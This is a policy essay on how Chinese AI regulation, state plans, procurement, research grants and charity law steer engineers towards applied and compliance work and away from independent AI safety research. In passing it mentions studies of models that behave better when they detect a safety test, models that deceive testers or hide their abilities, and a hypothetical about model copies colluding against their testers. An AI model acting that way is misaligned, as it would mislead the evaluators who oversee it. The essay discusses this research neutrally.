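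A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up from Peking University and contacted sellers of filing services on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, who quoted between ¥15,000 and ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if the CAC rejected them. Such sums hardly matter to Alibaba, but months of waiting can hurt a start-up whose product may soon be out of date. Many local governments also make filing a condition for subsidies, which gives small firms another reason to pay.

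Larger firms sell more thorough services. BotSmart offers "ideological alignment" testing and uses its own model to grade other models' answers. RealAI sells filing help but also works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and loss of control, and it publishes good safety research. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has said that it uses the internet company NetEase to test for dangerous capabilities before launch. Some companies buy this kind of testing even though no rule requires it, but RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has. ChinaTalk also observes that regulators have reacted little to leading Chinese companies' poor results on frontier safety benchmarks.

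Enforcement has a similar effect. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) covers a CAC campaign against abuses of AI. The regulator had the companies behind the well-known chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot inspect their own products and improve their blocking of content harmful to minors. Officials across the country removed more than 5.6 million illegal items during the campaign.

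The police have been more critical. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published the results of its inspections of filed and registered AI services. *IT之家's 公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) quotes its conclusion that most operators still concentrate their protective resources on making models "say fewer wrong things", and lack verifiable control over outputs and data. The ministry added that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. The police may have an interest in finding fault with a system the CAC runs, but they had inspected the companies, which few outside analysts can do. They wanted better data protection and cybersecurity, so their criticism creates no more demand for tests of deception than the CAC's rules do.

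The inspections also suggest that companies do less than the standard requires. More than 60% of those inspected had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). Suppliers to one leading developer trained outsourced data labellers without the developer's knowledge. The American researchers who published the English translation of the standard had already doubted that its stricter parts could be enforced in such a competitive industry. If companies skimp even on mandatory content work, that work may take up less of their engineers' time than the thresholds suggest, and they are unlikely to do voluntary work on frontier risks.

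This fits Graylin's finding that the leading laboratories treat safety as a compliance duty. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models more broadly, but Graylin and colleagues report little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release or that its findings affect approval, so developers can apparently ignore its results.

A law can create demand for this kind of testing. *The Star's Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report, contrasts China's rules with a California law that requires companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system escapes human control or causes mass deaths. This gives Californian developers a legal reason to employ someone to think about loss of control.

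In November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) said the commission was speeding up legislation on the whole life cycle of AI models, from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that the official also called on developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Sacks describes a September ruling by the Supreme People's Court that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injury or damage. Liability could give companies a reason to look for dangers that are not on any checklist. But a state-led safety benchmark that officials began building in July is aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Richard Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

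### How far engineers shape the rules

Several scholars object to the account given so far, in which the state sets the rules and engineers obey them. If companies and researchers help write the rules, what the rules reward partly reflects what they already wanted.

Sheehan breaks the final text of a regulation into its terms and requirements, then traces each one back through state media, academic debate, company lobbying and the bureaucracy. He traces the protections for gig workers in the recommendation rules, for example, to a 2020 magazine article on how delivery apps endangered their riders. The article drew on work by Chinese sociologists of labour and caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules covered workers' schedules. Technology companies also influenced regulation, persuading regulators to replace the word "deepfake" with the less ominous "deep synthesis".

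Research on delivery riders changed a binding rule, which is an important counterexample to the claim that China discourages research on AI's social effects. But the researchers were sociologists, and the company staff in Sheehan's account were mostly defending their business. Sheehan also found that the original concern about online content remained central to both regulations. His method is better at explaining what got into a regulation than at finding proposals that officials never took up.

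Regulators also softened the 2023 measures. According to the New York Times report, the first draft required all training data to comply with the state's information controls, which would have set companies back by months. The final version applied the controls only to output that the public could see. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told the newspaper that some influential companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. The 2025 standard partly reversed the change by bringing back a check on training data, with a 5% tolerance.

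Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue in a 2026 paper, *State, society, and market*, that the state, companies and society make China's AI rules together. Northeastern University's *AI governance is not just top-down in China, research finds* summarises their evidence, which consists largely of examples. For instance, Chen argues that ByteDance has a commercial reason to filter what children see, because angry parents would stop using its apps. Another example is that DeepSeek's chatbot will not answer prompts critical of Xi Jinping's government. This supports the opposite view, that the state sets the rules, since the company is avoiding trouble with the censors. Chen accepts that the paper does not settle how much power companies and society have in an authoritarian system.

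If ByteDance would filter children's content to satisfy parents even without a rule, then some of the content work engineers do at Chinese companies is not the result of state regulation. Companies elsewhere also filter what children see, for similar reasons. It is much harder to think of customers who would demand the filtering of political keywords.

Engineers have a more direct role in the technical standards. About forty organisations drafted the 2025 standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax, all of which have to meet it. They also included RealAI and NetEase, which sell safety services. The main drafters include a Yang Min, almost certainly the Fudan University dean who led a study of how models behave better when they detect a safety test. The standard contains no test for that behaviour, and the published text does not show whether the experts on deception asked for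 one. TC260 has since admitted Concordia AI, which follows such risks closely, to its new working group on AI safety.

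## How state plans, money and procurement favour applied work

Plans, grants and government contracts in China affect whether a company builds a chatbot, whereas the filing rules only set out what it must check before launching one. A national goal passes down through ministries, provinces and research funders, and officials at each level make it more specific and easier to measure. It reaches engineers as a call for proposals with a deadline and numerical targets.

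### Promotion and restriction since 2017

When the State Council published its AI plan in 2017, China's leaders mostly thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, according to Singer and Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment. Central and local governments financed AI companies through an existing method, state-run venture capital funds, of which they set up an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. Provinces competed for firms with research parks and subsidies. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, though private and foreign investors supplied part of the money.

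From 2020, the authorities cracked down on large technology companies. They stopped the stock market flotation of the finance company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so the leadership could tolerate harm to some large companies. But the crackdown fell mainly on consumer platforms. The state was a big customer for facial recognition, and Chinese firms such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for it in these years. Engineers who worked on police cameras therefore had a growing market at a time when those who worked on recommendation feeds faced a new regulator.

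The loosening that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 came during an economic slump. Growth in 2022 was only about 3%, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. DeepSeek's R1 model restored official confidence in early 2025, but venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the same quarter was almost 50% lower than a year earlier.

Confidence and a weak economy push policy in opposite directions, and Singer and Sheehan did not try to predict which would have more influence. Since then the government has both promoted and restricted AI. The State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025, and the CAC introduced labelling rules and then limits on AI companions. Engineers can avoid much of the restriction by working on AI for factories or hospitals, where the output rarely touches politics and the public may never see it. The rules therefore make applied work more attractive, though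 nobody wrote them for that purpose.

### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

The State Council's AI Plus policy (2025) calls for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not define the rate, so officials have some freedom in how they meet the targets. Most of the policy describes uses of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government, some as specific as crop breeding and elderly care.

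The State Council also asked for other kinds of research, including work on new model architectures and cheaper ways to train models, and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits. One of the last points in its document covers safety, including hallucinations and algorithmic bias. The State Council also asked for in-depth research on how AI affects human judgement and ethical norms, but it did so in a paragraph on methods in philosophy and the social sciences, so an engineer could easily conclude that the request is meant for researchers in those fields.

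Ministries then wrote plans for their own sectors. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, commits officials to selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises and bringing three to five general-purpose models into deep use in factories, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Because the plan calls for only a few such models, companies that build them have a reason to assign some of their staff to factory problems.

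The five-year plan that began in 2026 extends AI Plus to 2030. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Capability research has a firmer place than before, as the government wants to explore paths towards general AI. It also lists the interpretability of algorithms among its research priorities and promises risk management over the whole life cycle of an AI system. Most of the text still fits AEI's view that Beijing mainly wants adoption, but the plan weakens the argument that the state has no interest in more capable models.

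Changes to how engineers are assessed may matter more to them than any of this. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government will promote judging applied research mainly by feedback from users and the market. New technologies and products will be "an important basis" for performance appraisals, professional titles and places in talent programmes. A professional title is a formal rank that affects pay and standing, and some state funders accept applications only from people with a senior one. Shipping a product can therefore help an engineer qualify for grants.

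The same passage protects basic research, which assessors are to judge by its originality and academic value. A university group that studies how models deceive their testers could claim that protection. A company team would find it harder to claim for the same work, which has no users or market.

### Local leaders and what they can count

Provinces and cities do much of the spending, and their leaders want results that their superiors will notice. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin learned that superiors assess regional leaders on four measures: job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation output, and social stability. Graylin and colleagues cite no official document for the list, but it fits how local governments behave. Liaoning, a province of old heavy industry, responded to AI Plus with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion)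 by 2027.

An AI firm that equips factories can help a mayor do well on the first three measures. A small group that studies loss of control employs few people and pays almost no tax. Its papers might count as innovation output, and a city that wants a reputation for science could value them. The stability measure gives officials a reason to care about job losses, a social effect of AI, but they may prefer a retraining scheme to a study that shows how many jobs will go.

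Local governments often offer support other than cash. Graylin lists office space, faster logistics, limited computing and telecoms resources, and access to city and provincial leaders, which people often described as the most valuable. The five-year plan also encourages governments to buy computing services and aims to lower costs for small firms. Computing power is scarce in China, so a start-up that qualifies for it gains more than it would from a cash subsidy of the same value. In principle, a safety laboratory could benefit just as much.

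Numerical targets can also produce a lot of waste. In DigiChina's forum, the consultant Kendra Schaefer describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without regard for demand or the capacity of the local grid. The new plan tries to stop this kind of building. The 70% and 90% targets carry a similar risk, because a high adoption figure could include many agents that nobody needs but that engineers still spent time building.

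Government investment funds favour financially safe applications for another reason. In *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026), an episode of the podcast Differentiated Understanding, Sheehan explains that local governments learned to invest through property, where they expected a steady return of about 10% a year. They are not used to most start-ups failing. One person told Sheehan that founders fear ending up in jail if they lose the government's money, and many small firms avoid it if they can. That caution makes a factory contract look better than open-ended research on either capability or safety. It also limits the state's influence, since founders who refuse the money need not follow the plan.

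### What research funders ask for

No published figure shows what share of China's public AI research money goes to safety or social questions. The calls for proposals give a partial picture, because they show which research officials asked for.

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the largest source of grants for basic research. In 2025 it supported 58,800 projects across all sciences with 37.07 billion yuan (Li, 2026, *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*). Its science fund budget for 2026 is 41.86 billion yuan, or about $6 billion (CGTN, 2026).

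*可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) is the project guide for an NSFC programme on "interpretable" and general next-generation AI. None of its 11 topics is about deception or about keeping a model to its overseers' intentions, although the programme's title sounds close to safety research. The topics include the design of fusion reactors, a model for reading pathology slides, and an AI system for developing aircraft engines that must lead to at least three working prototypes. One theoretical topic is about why larger models perform better, which is capability research, and its applicants must train a new architecture that beats the standard one. A topic on world models, which simulate how a physical scene will develop, includes safe decision-making for robots.

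A year earlier, the NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* also encouraged uses of AI in physics, biology and materials science. The 2026 guide provides for about nine projects with direct funding of 2 to 5 million yuan each and at most about 30 million yuan in total, less than a tenth of one per cent of the NSFC's budget. The foundation also funds projects that researchers propose themselves, and some of those may be about alignment. Alignment's absence from the guide shows that officials did not solicit such work there, but it is weak evidence that they would refuse to fund it.

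The national major project on AI continues the ambitions of the 2017 plan but is more openly practical. Its first call of 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, covers at most 43 projects, nearly all of them tools for using AI in science. Up to 18 would build AI agents for fields such as drug discovery and crop breeding. Each of these projects has two years to reach a task success rate of 95%, attract 30,000 scientific users and contribute to five scientific breakthroughs, which leaves little time to explore what else the agent might do.

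Three of the 43 projects, or 7%, are about reliability. Three teams will compete to build tools that detect and repair scientific hallucinations, such as invented references or experiments that nobody could carry out. The tools must catch at least 90% of false citations and cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15%. The task also covers attacks through outside tools that an agent uses, so it includes some cybersecurity work. But the 7% is a share of projects in a single call, and hallucination is a safety problem that also makes products less useful. The figure therefore does not measure the state's spending on frontier safety, which could be higher or lower.

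The call's funding rule probably matters as much as its topics. Applicants must raise at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan from the central government. A group that builds an agent for drug discovery can ask a pharmaceutical company for the money. A group that studies whether the agent hides its mistakes has to find a partner willing to fund research that could expose a product's flaws, or a local government that is unusually interested in the question.

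The rules also limit lead researchers and core team members to two national projects at once, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). A senior professor who already has such a role in two applied projects therefore cannot take one in a safety project under the same rules.

Provincial calls focus even more on industrial use. Jiangsu, an industrial province north of Shanghai, set six AI tasks on industry models, agents and robots in *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南*. A model built for one industry must be at least 20% more accurate than a general-purpose model on the same data, and respond within 50 milliseconds while handling about a thousand requests at once. The province also requires models to be safe, trustworthy and compliant.

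*2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*, a guide to applying for research projects in the inland province of Hunan, includes the built-in safety of large models as one item in a list of algorithm topics. It describes a device for treating chronic nerve pain in much more detail. The team must predict pain with at least 80% accuracy and obtain a licence for the highest-risk class of medical device. An engineer in Hunan could cite the guide to support a safety project, but would find much clearer requirements for the pain device.

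The state also funds research on social questions, usually through separate channels. According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Department of Management Sciences Emergency Management Project Phase II* (2026), the NSFC's management science department invited proposals in June 2026 on AI's effects on employment, education, healthcare and governance. For researchers with senior titles, the project does not count towards the NSFC's usual limit of two projects at a time. The timing fits a change in official concerns. In early 2024, Sheehan asked Chinese policy experts to rank seven AI risks, and they put effects on jobs sixth. By early 2025, some of them told Sheehan that thinking in policy circles had changed a great deal.

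This call shows that the Chinese state does pay for research on AI's social effects. It pays for work on questions that help it manage the economy, such as which jobs are at risk. Nothing in the call suggests an interest in, for example, whether police use of facial recognition is fair. Because the management science department runs the call, engineers who build hiring software are unlikely to come across the results on their own.

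### Evidence from police contracts

Calls for proposals show what the state asks for, but not whether its money changes what firms do. The best evidence on that comes from facial recognition. Using government procurement records, software registrations and information on the firms, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that firms wrote more commercial software as a result of police contracts that gave them access to a lot of data.

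A police contract also brings a firm money and prestige, so a later rise in the firm's output would not by itself show the effect of the data. The economists therefore compared only firms that had won such contracts, and asked whether output rose more where the contract came with more video. The general advantages of having the state as a customer cannot easily explain the gap they found.

The proposed explanation is that data and trained algorithms can serve more than one purpose. A firm that develops street facial recognition for the police can sell a version to shops or office buildings. The state's need for surveillance therefore encouraged commercial applications that the state had not ordered.

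A related paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), examines why local governments buy facial recognition technology. It uses data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database of news reports, and almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. The firms that won such contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years, including commercial software, and became more likely to export.

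The paper also tests whether the cameras reduced protest. It does this indirectly, using the weather, since people protest more on some kinds of day than others. Good protest weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. This part of the argument is the least secure, because news reports miss many protests and areas that buy cameras may also hire more police. The links from unrest to contracts and from contracts to software do not depend on it.

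Both studies support the premise that the state rewards applied work, and they use a causal design that most writing on Chinese AI lacks. Neither measured safety research or research on social effects, so they can't establish whether contracts drew engineers away from those fields. They count software products but don't measure their quality. Both also cover the years before large language models. Police video is excellent training data for a camera system but of little use for a chatbot, so a government contract gives a language-model company less of this kind of advantage.

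Health may be a closer modern parallel. Graylin met a firm that said it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, with complete records and more than 4,000 kinds of test. Data on that scale would pull engineers towards medical models, much as video pulled them towards face recognition. But this is one company's own account, and nobody has yet run the comparison for health that Beraja and colleagues ran for cameras.

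### Would the market have set the same agenda?

International computer vision research is also linked to surveillance, which is a reason to doubt that China's government turned a neutral field into a surveillance industry. In the *Nature* paper *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, Kalluri and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading international computer vision conference and over 23,000 patents that cite them. Most of the papers and patents they examined closely were about extracting data on people, often on faces and other body parts. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

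American organisations such as Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University are among those behind this work. The paper also documents that technical writing often calls people "objects", which lets a researcher work on tracking humans without mentioning them. So engineers in freer countries also chose this subject in large numbers, and also tended not to discuss its purpose. A patent does not prove that anyone built the system, and the study did not test why researchers in each country choose their topics. It does show that an interest in watching people is not a sign of Chinese state direction. The Chinese state added its own very large purchases and a great deal of video.

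The American government also promotes applied AI. Chorzempa finds striking similarities between its AI Action Plan and China's new five-year plan, since both aim to speed up the development and spread of AI and support open-source models. The main difference is that the American government relies more on removing obstacles, while the Chinese government directs resources itself.

Private funders in China often want similar work. Ant Group, the finance company whose stock market listing the authorities stopped in 2020, now pays for university research on general AI through NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026). The fund offers 300,000 yuan per project for cutting-edge work that fits industry's needs. A professor who relied on funds like this one instead of state grants would probably still do capability or applied research.

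Competition also favours applied work. Graylin found that text models earn little inside China, so laboratories increasingly depend on customers abroad. Those customers can easily switch to another model, which gives engineers a strong reason to make theirs better or cheaper even without instructions from a ministry. Investors in China are also much less generous than those in the United States. Sheehan says one of the most common misunderstandings about Chinese AI companies is that the government gives them endless cash.

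The state's effect is easier to see in companies that sell to it. Sheehan recalls from interviews with Zhipu that the company earns perhaps 40% of its revenue from custom applications for state-owned enterprises, local governments and similar customers. Without those customers, a large part of its staff would need different work, and some might move to its general models. Procurement probably does favour applications over capabilities here, which is different from favouring both over safety.

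DeepSeek's early years are the best available test of what AI engineers in China work on when private money funds them instead of the state. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, financed the company, and its engineers worked on general-purpose models rather than the factory and hospital uses that officials were promoting. This work produced the model that restored Beijing's confidence in 2025. State funding cannot explain the engineers' choice of research, although state-funded Chinese universities trained many of them.

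The state became involved with DeepSeek after the company had succeeded. According to reports that Singer and Sheehan cite, provincial authorities began to screen its potential investors, told headhunters not to approach its staff, and had some employees hand in their passports. The national chip fund has since invested in the company. Graylin describes DeepSeek as now partially state-owned, but does not give the size of the stake or a source for it. According to Graylin, the company has no conventional business model, and its value rests partly on the expectation that the state will support it.

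According to Graylin, the state's investment in DeepSeek has not so far moved the company towards the government's list of applications. In July 2026 DeepSeek still intended to release its models openly, and it was working on models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, because it considers this necessary for general AI. This is weak evidence that ownership doesn't decide what engineers study, since the investment is recent and the owners may want exactly this. An investor that wants a national champion in general AI has no reason to move the company's engineers to welding robots. It might have a reason to ask for more work on safety, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it has done so.

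## Why few safety researchers work outside the state and the companies

Researchers in California or London can ask charities to fund work that interests neither the government nor companies, and much of the Western field of AI safety began that way. In October 2026 Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk that the lack of such charities holds back Chinese safety research more than any belief about AI does. He disagrees both with people who think the Chinese are too optimistic about technology to worry and with those who say after each speech by Xi Jinping that China has embraced AI safety. Chinese graduates who care about AI risk still have to find a "real" job eventually, he writes, so safety remains "more of a hobby".

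On this account, Chinese law keeps charities close to the state and makes foreign grants hard to receive, so few independent groups can pay salaries. Most people who want to study AI risk therefore have to work for a university, a state-backed laboratory or a company, where managers have a say in what they study. This is hardest on young researchers with unpopular ideas, because few employers outside these institutions can hire them.

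### What the Charity Law allows

Private giving in China grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, but corruption scandals followed. Legislators passed the Charity Law in 2016 partly to restore order. It gave charities a clearer legal status, and in return they had to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision.

The current *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) includes developing science and education in its list of charitable purposes, and nothing in it rules out AI safety. A founder applies to the civil affairs department, which normally has 30 days to decide. A new charity may immediately raise money from its own sponsors, council and members, but must wait a year before applying to collect from the public. Under these rules, one rich patron would be enough to start a foundation for safety research.

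In practice, officials have a lot of discretion. *Ten Years After the Charity Law* (Wu, 2026) finds that fewer than 2% of China's registered non-profits have charity status. Small groups usually raise money online through a foundation that holds a public fundraising permit, and the authorities have pressed some foundations to drop these groups. Officials used to tolerate unregistered groups, but in 2018 they began a series of campaigns against "illegal" organisations and penalised more than 14,000 in the first. A few friends in Beijing who called themselves a safety institute without registering would now be taking a legal risk.

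Wu interviewed 37 people from 30 grassroots groups in southern China in 2021 and 2022. Those Wu describes worked on issues such as labour and LGBT rights, which are more sensitive than testing language models, so a technical group may face less danger than their experience suggests.

On 29 December 2023, the standing committee of China's legislature added a clause to Article 4 of the Charity Law that puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The clause took effect on 5 September 2024, according to the amending decision of the National People's Congress (2023). Corvino's essay quotes it while explaining the 2016 reform, so a reader could easily take it to be part of the original law. *Civil Society* (2024), a report by the CECC, a US government commission on China, notes that the draft had put the clause in Article 5. ICNL, an organisation that specialises in non-profit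 law, still places it in Article 5.

A clause that took effect in late 2024 cannot explain why no Chinese funder of AI safety had appeared by then, but the supervision that dates from 2016 might. The 2023 changes also did little to encourage new donors, because they left out the incentives for individuals that many people had expected, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s revised charity law lacks incentives to spur donations*.

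### Foreign money needs a Chinese partner

Corvino thinks a second law, the Overseas NGO Law, may matter more for AI safety. It has governed foreign non-profits in mainland China since January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was the law's main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities*.

Suppose a Californian foundation wants to give $100,000 to a recent graduate in Beijing who studies whether models hide their abilities. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016) offers two routes. One is to open an office in China, which the foundation can do if it has been active abroad for more than two years. It must first find an approved Chinese organisation willing to supervise it and then register with the police. It must also submit a plan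 of its projects and spending every year.

The other route is a temporary project with a Chinese partner. The partner must be a state body, a public institution such as a state university, a "people's organisation" such as the official trade union, or a registered social organisation. Private companies and individuals cannot be partners. The partner obtains any approvals, files the papers with the police 15 days before the project starts, and receives the money in its own bank account. If the project lasts more than a year, the partner has to file again.

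If the foundation wires the money directly to the graduate, the police can confiscate it. In serious cases they can detain those responsible for up to ten days, including a recipient who knowingly took part. The graduate therefore has to persuade an institution to act as host, and the institution can refuse because it dislikes the topic.

The law makes an exception for foreign schools and institutes of science and engineering that cooperate with Chinese counterparts. They follow other state rules instead, so a laboratory at an American university can work with one at Tsinghua without using either route. This gives universities another advantage over independent groups, although Peking University's research office still posts the law on its pages about managing international science projects.

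Foreign non-profits still operate in China. By January 2025, 779 had registered offices, and the police had received more than 6,600 filings for temporary projects (Kuo 2025, *Mark Sidel on China's Oversight of Foreign NGOs*). ChinaFile cites a Tsinghua University estimate that about 10,000 operated there before the law, but many of those never had an office, so comparing that figure with the 779 would exaggerate the fall.

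Corvino cites Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British think tank ODI, who found that many Chinese non-profits that used to get 80–90% of their funding from abroad were getting 80–90% of it at home a few years after the law. This shift does not show how much money they lost, because their domestic income may have grown. Wu's interviews give clearer cases of harm. One rights group closed when its foreign funds ran out, because it did not expect approval for more. In 2020, a local government rejected an overseas funder's long-running project, which left several groups in financial trouble.

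### Is there too little money, or too little interest?

Chinese donors gave 151 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) to charity in 2023, according to *Chinese charitable donations total 151b in 2023* (Liu, 2025). Companies supplied about 77% of it and individuals 22%. Americans gave $557 billion that year, 27 times as much (Giving USA, *Giving reached a high in current dollars but did not outpace inflation*, 2024). The American economy is larger than China's, but less than twice as large. Individuals supplied 67% of the American total, foundations 19% and companies 7%, according to a table in the Colorado Secretary of State's *2024 Annual Report on Charitable Solicitations in Colorado* (2024).

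The gap has probably widened since. American giving rose to $592.5 billion in 2024, according to Giving USA (2025). Caixin's *China's Corporate Giving Falls as Philanthropy Shifts Beyond Cash* (2026) reports that Chinese giving fell by 8.7% to 126 billion yuan that year, the fourth annual fall in a row. These figures come from a different series that can't be combined with the earlier Chinese one, because its implied total for 2023 is only about 138 billion yuan.

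The split between corporate and individual donors may matter more than the total donated. Individuals can fund a stranger with an unusual theory without answering to anyone, but companies answer to shareholders and regulators, so they have good reason to choose a hospital or a school. Health received 37% of Chinese donations in 2023 and education 25%, and Corvino reports that 70% of the country's largest philanthropists gave to education.

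But the totals do not show that China is short of money for AI safety. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, several times the $250 million to $600 million that Corvino estimates Western philanthropy gives to AI safety each year. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and Corvino accepts that one or two enthusiasts among them could pay for a sizeable field.

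Chinese universities do receive large private gifts. Gifts of at least 10 million yuan totaled 12.17 billion yuan in 2024, about 2.3 times the 2023 figure, according to Caixin's *Mega Donations Push China’s University Fundraising to Historic High* (2026). A gift of 10 million yuan is twice the direct funding of the largest project in the NSFC's 2026 guide on next-generation AI. A donor who cared about deceptive models could pay a professor to study them without founding a charity.

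It is unclear why no rich donor has done this on a large scale. The law may be part of the reason if donors avoid causes that officials have not already approved. Donors may also distrust charities, which Caixin's *China's Charitable Giving Declines Amid Wobbly Economy and Fraud Scandals* (2026) suggests is one reason giving fell. Or they may not find AI risk convincing, in which case beliefs about AI would matter after all. Corvino's evidence doesn't rule this out, because it comes mainly from people who wanted jobs in the field, not from people who could have paid for them.

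### Two careers

Two hypothetical graduates, one in San Francisco and one in Beijing, both suspect that copies of the same model could learn to cooperate against the people testing them. No company has asked for research on this, and their professors find the idea far-fetched.

The graduate in San Francisco needs to convince only one person with money. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcaster Nathan Labenz calls this a great strength of the American system and credits it with the entire AI safety community there. The graduate can join a small non-profit or start one. Hubs for safety researchers, such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, bring such people together. If the first experiments fail, a patient donor may still pay for another year. If they succeed, the graduate can hire other people who share the suspicion. Most people with far-fetched ideas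 presumably never find a donor, but they can ask many, and if one refuses, another can still agree.

A graduate in Beijing who wants to work on AI safety will probably start with a doctorate, which Corvino describes as an underfunded route. The topic has to suit a supervisor, who may depend on state grants with numerical targets. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do safety work at Chinese companies to attend a top graduate school and publish in leading journals first. Needing to publish this way rewards students for choosing subjects that reviewers already recognise.

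After the doctorate, the main choices are a university, a state-backed laboratory, a think tank or a company. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to the October headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Any of these employers might welcome someone who can test models for deception, but the graduate would work mostly on the employer's questions. Starting an independent group would mean registering it, finding a Chinese donor, and doing without foreign grants unless an institution agreed to be its partner. By then, the graduate in San Francisco could have been working on the idea for several years.

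Moving abroad is another option, though foreign governments have made it harder. Since 2020 Britain has required security vetting for Chinese students seeking to do postgraduate work in AI, and American authorities now scrutinize Chinese researchers' backgrounds more closely. Studying abroad for more than six months can also disqualify someone from some public jobs in China, such as police posts.

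### The universities instead

Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and concluded that universities there do the work that non-profits do in the United States. The non-profits Labenz heard about were mostly service organisations that deal with well-recognised social problems. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) similarly reports that 20 of the 28 key safety research groups counted by Concordia AI are at universities.

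Chinese safety researchers are therefore mostly people who have risen through academic careers. Labenz asked one professor, who had published many papers on AI safety, whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch. The professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did that. These academics did not really read *AI 2027* either, an American scenario about a race to superintelligence, because it was "too political". Labenz found them much more like American professors than like the outsiders who founded the Western field. Labenz promised not to name anyone from the trip, so nobody else can check how typical this professor was.

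A professor has a salary and students, and can cite TC260's framework to defend an unusual topic, whereas a small charity can lose its income when an official rejects one application. Labenz thinks Chinese universities took up AI safety faster than American ones, although more slowly than American non-profits. If so, some technical topics may be safer to study in a Chinese university than in a Chinese charity, and a larger charitable sector would add less than Corvino hopes.

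The protection is weaker for criticism of the state. The authorities suspended Lao Dongyan's account despite her post at Tsinghua. Universities also do little for people no professor wants to supervise, who are Corvino's main concern.

### Would money be enough?

Nobody has measured how much money independent safety groups in China receive. Corvino writes that they have "basically no money" and describes those that exist as thinly staffed or financially opaque. Even the CnAISDA network began without a budget of its own. EconoTimes points out that the national donation figures do not separate AI safety from other science, so the claim that these groups have almost no money rests on how few jobs Corvino could find. That is reasonable evidence that money is scarce, but it can't show how large the funding gap with the West is.

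The party's beliefs about independent organisations help to cause the shortage of money. Wu describes the Charity Law as part of a deliberate effort to turn non-profits into service providers, and notes that a 2013 party document listed civil society among seven dangerous Western values. Corvino can still be right that beliefs about AI are not the main obstacle, since the same rules would hold back an independent group in almost any field.

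Beliefs about AI would probably still limit which safety research extra money could fund. Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. When Anthropic's chief executive urged American laboratories to slow down, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". A new Chinese foundation could probably pay for tests of whether models deceive people, but it would have much more trouble funding a study that recommended a pause in Chinese development.

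Foreign donors could offer more money than Chinese donors seem likely to give. Corvino expects Western giving to AI safety to pass $1 billion next year, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In May, Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, was looking for grantmakers with a China background, according to a job notice in ChinaTalk. But ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* concludes that Beijing treats foreign non-profits as a security issue first and a civil society issue second. According to ICNL, Chinese social organisations have to report international contacts and seek approval for foreign donations. Corvino doubts that the government would allow large foreign sums into Chinese organisations even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk.

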